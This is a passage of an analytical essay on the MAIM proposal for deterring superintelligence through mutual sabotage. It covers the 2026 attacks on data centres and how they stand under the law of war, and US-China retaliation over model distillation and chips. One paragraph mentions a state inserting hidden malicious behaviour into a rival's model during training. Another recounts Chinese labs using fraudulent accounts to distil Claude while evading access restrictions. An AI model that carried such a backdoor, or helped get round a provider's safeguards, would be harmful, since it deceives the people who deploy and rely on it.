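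They also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. This would leave a state's most valuable computers exposed, but rivals have accepted similar vulnerability before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack.

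MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, though. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, visible missiles, a known attacker and a counterattack that was almost certain to get through. They find most of these missing or doubtful with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard, because there a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to wreck a project before the project can be used. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply addresses the point about retaliation, but a state that attacks first needs better information than one that waits to be attacked, because it may be wrong about the danger.

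### A rule for when to strike

The following rule separates the judgements that a government has to make before it attacks. A government gains on balance from sabotage if

d × s × L > q × R

Here d is the probability that the project is what the government fears, s is the probability that sabotage works, L is the loss that successful sabotage would prevent, q is the probability of retaliation, and R is the loss that retaliation would cause.

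With invented values of L = 100, s = 0.4, q = 0.6 and R = 50, the expected loss from retaliation is 0.6 × 50 = 30. A government that is certain of the danger (d = 1) expects sabotage to avert a loss of 40, so it sabotages the project, while one that thinks the danger is as likely as not (d = 0.5) expects to avert a loss of only 20 and holds back. Sabotage is worthwhile only if d is above 0.75, and this threshold varies considerably with the other values.

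| Change to the example | The government strikes if d is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Secrecy lowers the chance of retaliation to 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Better methods raise the chance of success to 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Sabotage only delays the project and averts a loss of 50 | No value of d is high enough |
| Retaliation costs 100 | No value of d is high enough |

The effect of secrecy is worrying. A government that expects to escape blame would attack a project that is probably harmless.

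The rule compares striking now with never striking, but a government can also wait. Suppose it puts d at 0.9 and can learn within three months whether the danger is real. Striking now is worth 36 − 30 = 6. If sabotage will still work with probability 0.4 in three months, waiting is worth 0.9 × (40 − 30) = 9, because the government won't attack if the fear turns out to be false. But if the rival is moving its computers underground and the chance of success will fall to 0.2, an attack in three months won't be worthwhile even against a proven danger. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the government strikes now and may attack a project that it would have found harmless had it waited.

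### Can a state see what its rival is building?

Jason Ross Arnold challenges d, the estimate of the danger, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Foreign intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but these are imperfect measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and hardware than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them.

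A state may overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI project. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design and let China take a decisive lead. Arnold also argues that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, that the work is spread over many companies and sites, and that spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology. Each side may also decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack if the other suspects a breakthrough.

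Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and could be reduced by verification. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

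The strength of this reply depends on what states would do without MAIM. If they would plan to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, agreed limits can only help. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already part of a military cyber unit's job. But a military with such plans may still lack political permission to use them. If MAIM made these attacks seem normal, a state might respond to a false alarm with an attack instead of a diplomatic protest. Verification would help most, but the AI-assisted inspections do not yet exist, and Arnold worries that they might arrive too late.

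Even if a state could observe a rival's AI work perfectly, it would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous project. Wildeford and Delaney, drawing on work by RAND researchers, warn of "salami slicing", in which the leading state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A training run 20 per cent larger than the last one is not an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. The builder, meanwhile, might be willing to keep its rival's estimate of d below the level that would lead to a strike, but it does not know the estimate or the level.

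Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line, and would regard an attack as clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how much damage would make it respond with force. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No NATO member has announced exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it knew that nothing would happen.

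These examples show that vague threats can deter, but both concern acts that everyone would recognize as hostile. AI research is a normal activity for companies, and they are automating it gradually. Delaney himself calls recursion a fuzzy and continuous threshold. In the giant-cluster test case, the rival could not tell from its satellite pictures whether the chips were being used to design a better model or to run a translation service.

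### Would sabotage work?

The chance of success, s, depends partly on what a government means by success. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a determined state, which could rebuild a wrecked data centre, move the training elsewhere, divide it among many sites or put it underground. Delaney counts sabotage as significant only if it delays the project by at least six months. A delay helps a saboteur that can use the time to catch up or negotiate, but one that expects to be just as vulnerable six months later still faces most of the loss.

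The record of cyber operations partly supports the doubters. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that such operations have rarely had broad or lasting strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts to carry out complex ones at scale. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts, so past operations are a less reliable guide to future ones.

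Physical attacks are more certain to do damage. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf caused structural damage and cut power (The Intercept, 2026). Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects will remain exposed because they need hardware worth billions of dollars in a few very large facilities. American building plans support their argument so far. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. These campuses would be hard to hide or move, though a state could defend them.

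Sabotage could also work by destroying trust in a model. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American system during training, or merely claim to have done so. The US military might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive work, even if its engineers found nothing wrong. A false claim would require almost no resources, but it would persuade fewer people each time it was repeated.

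A state could also stop a rival from pulling ahead by stealing its trained models, since they can be copied. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model under the security then in place. A state that expects to steal its rival's best model has less need to destroy it. Theft is less useful if the thief lacks the chips to run the model on the same scale, a weakness Delaney attributes to China.

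### How much is there to lose?

Critics also question L, the loss that sabotage would avert. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI improved at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States. If the gap stays that small, no state gains enough power to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that past gaps are a poor guide, because six months could bring many years' worth of progress once AI research is fully automated. Both sides agree that the gap in capability is what matters, but they disagree about whether automation will widen it.

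Nuclear weapons may also limit the loss, because a state that could still destroy its rival's cities would not be at the rival's mercy, however far behind it was in AI. The analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed, however, that a superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. According to commentary from LawAI, he may be right, but nuclear arsenals could prove quite resistant. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads would probably survive such an attack.

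A government doesn't need to be right about any of this to act on it. L in the strike rule is the loss that leaders believe they face, which they may have to judge before anyone has seen a superintelligence. According to Delaney, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever lead to one. Those doubts make Chinese sabotage less likely for now, but if the doubters changed their minds late and suddenly, the Chinese government would have little time to consider milder responses.

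### Would the target retaliate?

The argument for sabotage looks weakest on the right-hand side of the rule, q × R, which is the expected cost of retaliation. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China would have to consider the risk of nuclear war before attacking an American AI project, and that its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination. If the cost of retaliation in the example rises from 50 to 1,000 to represent nuclear war, a 4 per cent chance of such a war is enough to cancel the benefit of sabotage, even when the attacker is certain of the danger from the rival's project.

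Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with mild measures and raising the pressure gradually, so that the target has time to negotiate. A government that ruins one training run probably faces a much smaller q and R than one that launches missiles. But they also cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation as an example of a vague red line that works. If that threat protects the power grid from cyberattack, it may also protect an AI data centre and so deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

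Their claims about secrecy are also in tension. They argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they also want early attacks to show the target that it has crossed a line. In the test case of the secretly sabotaged run, the victim blames its own engineers. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation, but the victim gets no warning and may simply restart the run. To warn the victim, the attacker has to reveal itself, which raises the risk again.

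Early in the debate, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND warned of escalation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, including premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the bid for superintelligence, and that a rival who threatens to sabotage it is acting in self-defence. The target may reject that claim even if the law accepts it, because a government that regards its AI companies as ordinary businesses is likely to see an attack on them as aggression.

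### Does the threat stop the project?

For MAIM to work, the responder must be willing to attack and the builder must also be willing to give up its project. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the builder would. A state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing that successful sabotage would have taken. If sabotage has a 0.4 chance of success, a builder that carries on has a 0.6 chance of keeping its project. The threat therefore deters only if an attack would bring further losses, such as wasted investment or a wider war, or if stopping would bring some reward, such as a matching halt by the rival.

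Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the builder carries on. The builder would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods, above all recursion, if those were most likely to provoke an attack. And if it rejected talks and inspections while fortifying its data centres, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. This is plausible but weaker than the original claim, since a slower, costlier and better protected project may still succeed. The last point also assumes that only an aggressor would fortify, when a frightened state would do the same for the reasons that create the security dilemma.

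Delaney has estimated how likely the whole sequence is, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he thinks China is about 60 per cent likely to delay the American project by six months or more. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

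His figures also imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might continue its project in better protected facilities. The estimates are one researcher's judgements and have no track record. They are most useful for showing that someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can still expect the whole argument to fail.

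### Advice to Washington in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that states did not yet operate under clear MAIM principles. Most of the public advice in 2026 came from think tanks, and none of the proposals described here is government policy.

The most controversial was *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. One of its nine recommendations is a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" to prevent China from developing AGI. Others include better tracking of AI progress, diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets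 it first. Stokes also writes that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, which is a reason to set L lower than MAIM assumes.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* turned this into a call for air strikes. The passages it quotes are more cautious than its headline. Stokes discusses what a state that has fallen behind could do, and suggests that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists missiles and bombs as "the final option" and says they carry the greatest risk of escalation. That description is not a recommendation, and the exercise he does recommend could end with the conclusion that no attack would be worth the risk.

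The Chinese reaction followed the headlines. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treats the document as advocacy of military strikes, calls such talk indistinguishable from terrorism, and stresses the think tank's links to American officials. The newspaper has an interest in presenting Washington as aggressive, but a Chinese military planner would have some reason for concern on learning that a former White House official wanted the Pentagon to rehearse an intervention. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said at an online event that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI, and his report urges Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. In the strike rule, that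 means deciding how large d must be, which is better done before a crisis than during one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier series of AGI exercises at RAND in which participants discussed an invented national security crisis with someone playing the national security adviser.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter also a critic of MAIM, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, aims to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This resilience would reduce s for anyone who wanted to sabotage an American project. It would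 also reduce L for the United States if China took the lead, which would make the United States less tempted to strike.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise recommends protection, including another $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030 and federal security standards for data centres. Its reason is that a disrupted data centre could cause failures in power, water and other critical systems, a danger whether or not the attacker cares about superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher policy, in which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

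This advice to protect data centres conflicts with the MAIM proposal to keep them vulnerable. Once the defences are complete, they should discourage attack because sabotage would probably fail. The dangerous period is while the defences are being built, when a rival can see that its chance of success is falling and may strike before it disappears. A state could reduce that danger by protecting its data centres gradually and starting while its AI systems are still too weak for anyone to fear.

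## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

In 2026, states at war attacked data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, though no state is known to have wrecked a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Calling any of these attacks retaliation for the use of AI involves three claims that need separate evidence: that drones hit the site, that the attacker was responding to something its enemy had done, and that it was responding at least partly to the enemy's use of AI.

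### From Amazon's servers to Stargate UAE

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, and on 1 March its drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone that struck nearby damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

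It is well established that drones hit Amazon's data centres. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, but on 2 March it blamed drones, in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. The strikes crippled two of AWS's three Emirati server zones at once. Banking apps failed intermittently, and the taxi and delivery company Careem took 48 hours to restore its services fully (Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*). In September AWS concluded that it could not recover data that some customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

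American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. After a strike on a Tehran bank the following week, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of potential targets that included offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (RTHK, 2026). On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard itself named 18 firms as potential targets. It called American AI and communications companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

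In April an Iranian general threatened in a video to attack Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus near Abu Dhabi linked to OpenAI, if Iran's own infrastructure came under attack (Republic World, *Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google*). By September the Emirates were replacing the planned ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned in mid-October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. At the end of November he again threatened US-linked data centres if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Because these threats depend on what the United States does next, they may be meant to deter an attack as well as to promise revenge for one.

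### Did the Amazon sites help to choose targets in Iran?

Iranian state television justified the March strikes by saying that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Four weeks later, the Revolutionary Guard made the more specific charge that AI companies helped to select people for assassination.

The American military is a customer of Amazon's cloud, so part of Iran's case is well supported. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI systems helped American forces identify and rank roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Just Security mentions reports that the forces used Claude Code, an AI tool made by Anthropic, during the campaign. Amazon is the tool's main cloud provider, so this work presumably relied on Amazon data centres somewhere.

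There is no public evidence that the American military relied on the Gulf data centres Iran hit. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises an exception, and Just Security reported no known exception for the Gulf. Any military use of the sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because armies want computing close to the fighting to reduce delays in sending data. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise found no public information on whether these data centres were contributing to military operations.

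Armies rarely disclose where they run their software, so the lack of disclosure about these sites is only weak evidence that they were purely civilian. But Iran had good reason to publish proof of military use and doesn't appear to have done so. Just Security quotes Iranian state television saying that Iran attacked "to identify the role of these centres", which suggests that Iran did not yet know their role. That wording may come from the translation, since The Intercept reports that the purpose was to highlight the role. Amazon's cloud plausibly supported AI-assisted targeting, but it is unproven that these buildings did.

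### Strikes and counterstrikes on Russian and Ukrainian servers

Russia attacked several Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, and drones began hitting Russian data centres on 8 October. The accounts of the main strikes below come from EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*, Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) and, for December, CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

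| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Parkovy centre, Kyiv | Hit twice in a day; later shut down completely |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged; services ran from backup sites |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down; several television channels lost their broadcasts |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; operations suspended |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
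| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Unfinished site hit; one person killed in the city |
| 2 December | Data centre in Dnipro | Extent of damage unknown |

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and Sberbank, its largest bank, confirmed the attacks on their sites. Sberbank said its services were running normally, though users reported disruptions. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy did not explicitly claim the Yandex strikes, but after the one on Sasovo he said that Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" (Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, however, said Ukraine had used its drones at Kaluga (IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*), and it taunted Sberbank after the attack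 on Balakovo. Ukrainian authorities did not comment on that attack, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*.

Russia's defence ministry says that the Ukrainian sites process and transmit intelligence for the Ukrainian army. CNews lists the ministry's reasons for each site, but the ministry is the only source for them. The ministry also posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!". The post is at least as consistent with a wish to cut Ukrainians off from the internet as with a military purpose.

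The Yandex strikes may have set back Russian AI, an effect that Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) emphasises in its title. In 2021 Yandex said that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers it uses to train its YandexGPT model, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. Fire Point claimed that all three were unavailable after the third strike (UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"*), but Yandex has not said whether they were damaged. The supercomputers run on American chips that Russia would struggle to replace. However, an effect on AI doesn't prove that Ukraine struck the data centres because of AI, and Zelenskyy gave a different reason.

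The attacks continued into the winter. The October strikes also affected sites linked to the social media company VK and the Russian tax service, and President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for possible government use. By November, Russian companies were looking for backup servers in Kazakhstan and Belarus (TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*, 2026). That month, Russia reported hitting the server rooms of another Ukrainian operator, MKM Telecom (Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*). It then struck the site in Dnipro, which it said Ukrainian forces used to process intelligence and satellite images.

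### Retaliation in kind or a convenient target?

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex are the clearest case of retaliation in kind. Russia struck data centres first, and Zelenskyy gave those strikes as his motive. Ukraine might have attacked data centres anyway, since drones had been hitting the warehouses of Russian online retailers since midsummer, as Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) recounts. But Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reports no earlier confirmed major attack on a Russian data centre during the war. The timing suggests that the Russian strikes at least led Ukraine to attack sooner.

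Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says that the first strike may have been aimed at the machine-tool plant whose grounds the Sasovo data centre stands on. The plant supplies Russia's defence industry and is under British sanctions. However, drones hit two more Yandex sites within three days, which made it much less likely that the plant was the target.

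In the Gulf, the American and Israeli attack clearly provoked Iran's response, but Iran probably didn't choose Amazon's data centres because of anything Amazon did. They were large, American-owned, within range and not built to withstand a military attack. Iran was also hitting other non-military sites in the Gulf, so it probably didn't need an AI-related reason to hit these. Georgia Tech (2026) interprets the strikes as an attack on America's allies. On the public evidence, the data centres look like a convenient target, though proof that Iran knew of military work there would change this judgement.

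We cannot tell whether the bombing of the Tehran data centres was retaliation. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls it a response to the Amazon strikes four days earlier, but the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and might have hit these sites anyway. The motive for Russia's September campaign is also uncertain. If the Kyiv sites did process intelligence, Russia had a reason other than retaliation to attack them.

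### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict binds both sides in a war, whoever started it, so whether Iran could lawfully use force in the Emirates at all is a separate question. The law allows armies to attack military objectives but not civilian objects, which are all other objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law.

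According to Just Security, the condition of an effective contribution is fairly easy to meet. A data centre meets it by processing military intelligence or running a model that helps to choose targets. The building itself has to serve the army, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough, and neither is having been used before the war to train a model that the army now runs elsewhere. Future military use can count if it is planned and not just a vague possibility. The unfinished Sberbank site was due to host banking systems and a digital platform for the Russian state, and neither purpose is military in itself.

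A definite advantage has to be concrete rather than hypothetical. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site can still give the attacker such an advantage, but a smaller one.

The attacker must establish all this before it strikes, and must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. The definition doesn't depend on what the enemy did first, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres did not make Yandex's data centres military objectives. Ukraine needed grounds to believe that the sites served Russian forces, and Zelenskyy's explanation didn't provide any.

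Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, while Just Security finds too little public information for a definitive judgement. But under either analysis, the strikes were unlawful unless Iran had unpublished evidence of military use.

### A data centre shared by an army and hospitals

In the test case of the hosted targeting system, an army shares servers with banks and shops. Suppose hospitals also keep their patient records there. The site is still a military objective if the army uses it to choose targets and destroying it would hinder those operations. But the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

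Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers in the building counts as civilian damage. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so they leave out damage to the civilian servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include it. Lawyers have also not settled whether lost data counts as damage to an object, which matters to the customers whose files AWS could not recover. Inconvenience alone, such as a day-long banking app outage, does not count on either view.

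The disagreement matters less for hospitals, because foreseeable harm to patients counts under both views. Suppose the army can move its targeting system to another site within minutes, while the hospitals would lose their records for a week and some patients would probably die. The attack would probably be unlawful, because it would gain very little compared with the harm to patients. If the targeting system cannot run anywhere else and the hospitals have working backups, the attack would probably be proportionate.

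A real attacker would rarely know this much. Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites and hide the details for security. The attacker only has to consider the harm it can foresee, but it must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. In the ICRC's view, it must also look for a less harmful method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access and leaves the hospitals' servers running.

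Moffet and Travers take the stricter view that an attack on a data centre shared by military and civilian users may well be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations, which condemns an attack on a mostly civilian data centre when the attacker could have used a more focused method. Their argument is weaker when the attacker has no such method.

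The army that uses the servers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, for example by keeping military systems away from servers that hospitals need. South Korea built a separate military data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it more computing power than state facilities can.

### Why these attacks say little about a first strike in peacetime

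The attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable. Mediasat reports that rebuilding the Yandex sites could take up to six months if nobody attacks them again. A delay that long would only just meet Delaney's threshold for significant sabotage. A frontier developer with spare data centres might recover sooner, while a country cut off from advanced chips might take longer.

The attacks are much weaker evidence of whether a government would strike first in peacetime. Russia was already bombarding Ukraine, so Ukraine could expect little extra retaliation for attacking one more type of target. Iran was also already under attack. A state that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime would risk starting a war. By December, retaliation had not stopped Russian attacks on data centres even within the war in Ukraine, though Russia might have attacked more of them without it.

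None of the attackers claimed to be stopping an AI project that would one day threaten its survival. Russia was an unlikely source of such a threat. Sberbank puts Russian developers six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, and a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at up to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's refineries, ports and warehouses, so their attacks on data centres need not reflect a special fear of AI. Any government that considered a peacetime strike and decided against it has probably kept the decision secret, so the strikes that took place cannot be compared with any that were rejected.

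## Retaliation over models, chips and access between states and companies

In peacetime, governments and companies have retaliated over AI mainly by cutting each other off from models, chips and materials. Governments usually publish such measures, because companies can't obey rules they haven't seen. This makes the order of events clearer than with sabotage, but the motives are often just as hard to establish.

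### From fake accounts to a dispute between governments

The distillation dispute of 2026 began with complaints by companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had targeted skills such as reasoning and coding (TechCentral). None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

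The figures come from the accuser and measure how much Moonshot used Claude, not how much of a later Moonshot model's ability came from Claude. A company that only wanted to compare a rival's product with its own would also ask it many questions, but it would be unlikely to need hundreds of fraudulent accounts.

The White House took up the complaint in April, when its technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He also suggested that copied abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

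Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, in July. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it, switching between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then threatened financial sanctions and Entity List placement, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". China's commerce ministry replied with its charge of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused China substantive harm.

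Moonshot credits its progress to its own changes to the architecture. It may owe most of that progress to its own engineers even if it also trained on Claude's answers.

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the American security agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (MeriTalk). They also called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI (CyberScoop), which turned a complaint about companies into one about the Chinese state. Anthropic said the same month that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. The rise since February could reflect more copying, better detection or more companies in the count.

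Beijing replied the next day. The commerce ministry said Washington wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. It threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" (Xinhua). Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the allegations about particular companies. That omission is weak evidence that the allegations are true, since the ministry may not know how Chinese companies train their models.

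### What followed the threats

Neither government appears to have carried out its threat over distillation by early December. The United States did take other steps against Chinese AI companies, but it gave other reasons for them.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. They included his start-up and MiraclePlus, an investment programme that the department said had given the start-up seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing and hoped to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication" (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). The next day the Department of Homeland Security ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from federal civilian computer systems because they might send sensitive data to China (Steptoe's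 *Sanctions Update*, 2026). The sanctions concerned stolen documents and the removal order concerned data security, so neither was formally a penalty for distillation.

A new chip rule may hurt Moonshot more than either. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)). The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

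Washington presents the rule as closing a loophole in its export controls. But it also tightened chip exports to five countries, including Thailand, where Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. So the rule addresses one of the July complaints, though it applies to every Chinese developer.

### A stated reprisal and an ambiguous one

China's clearest reprisal of the year came before the quarrel over Kimi K3. On 22 June the commerce ministry put ten American companies on its export control list, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said this was a response to Washington's expansion of a list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

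The American listing came first and the ministry gave it as the motive, so there is little reason to doubt that China's action in June was retaliation. The choice of targets suggests a second motive. Several of the ten make drones or military equipment, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. If they succeed, China will lose some of its power over American manufacturers, which may be why it chose them.

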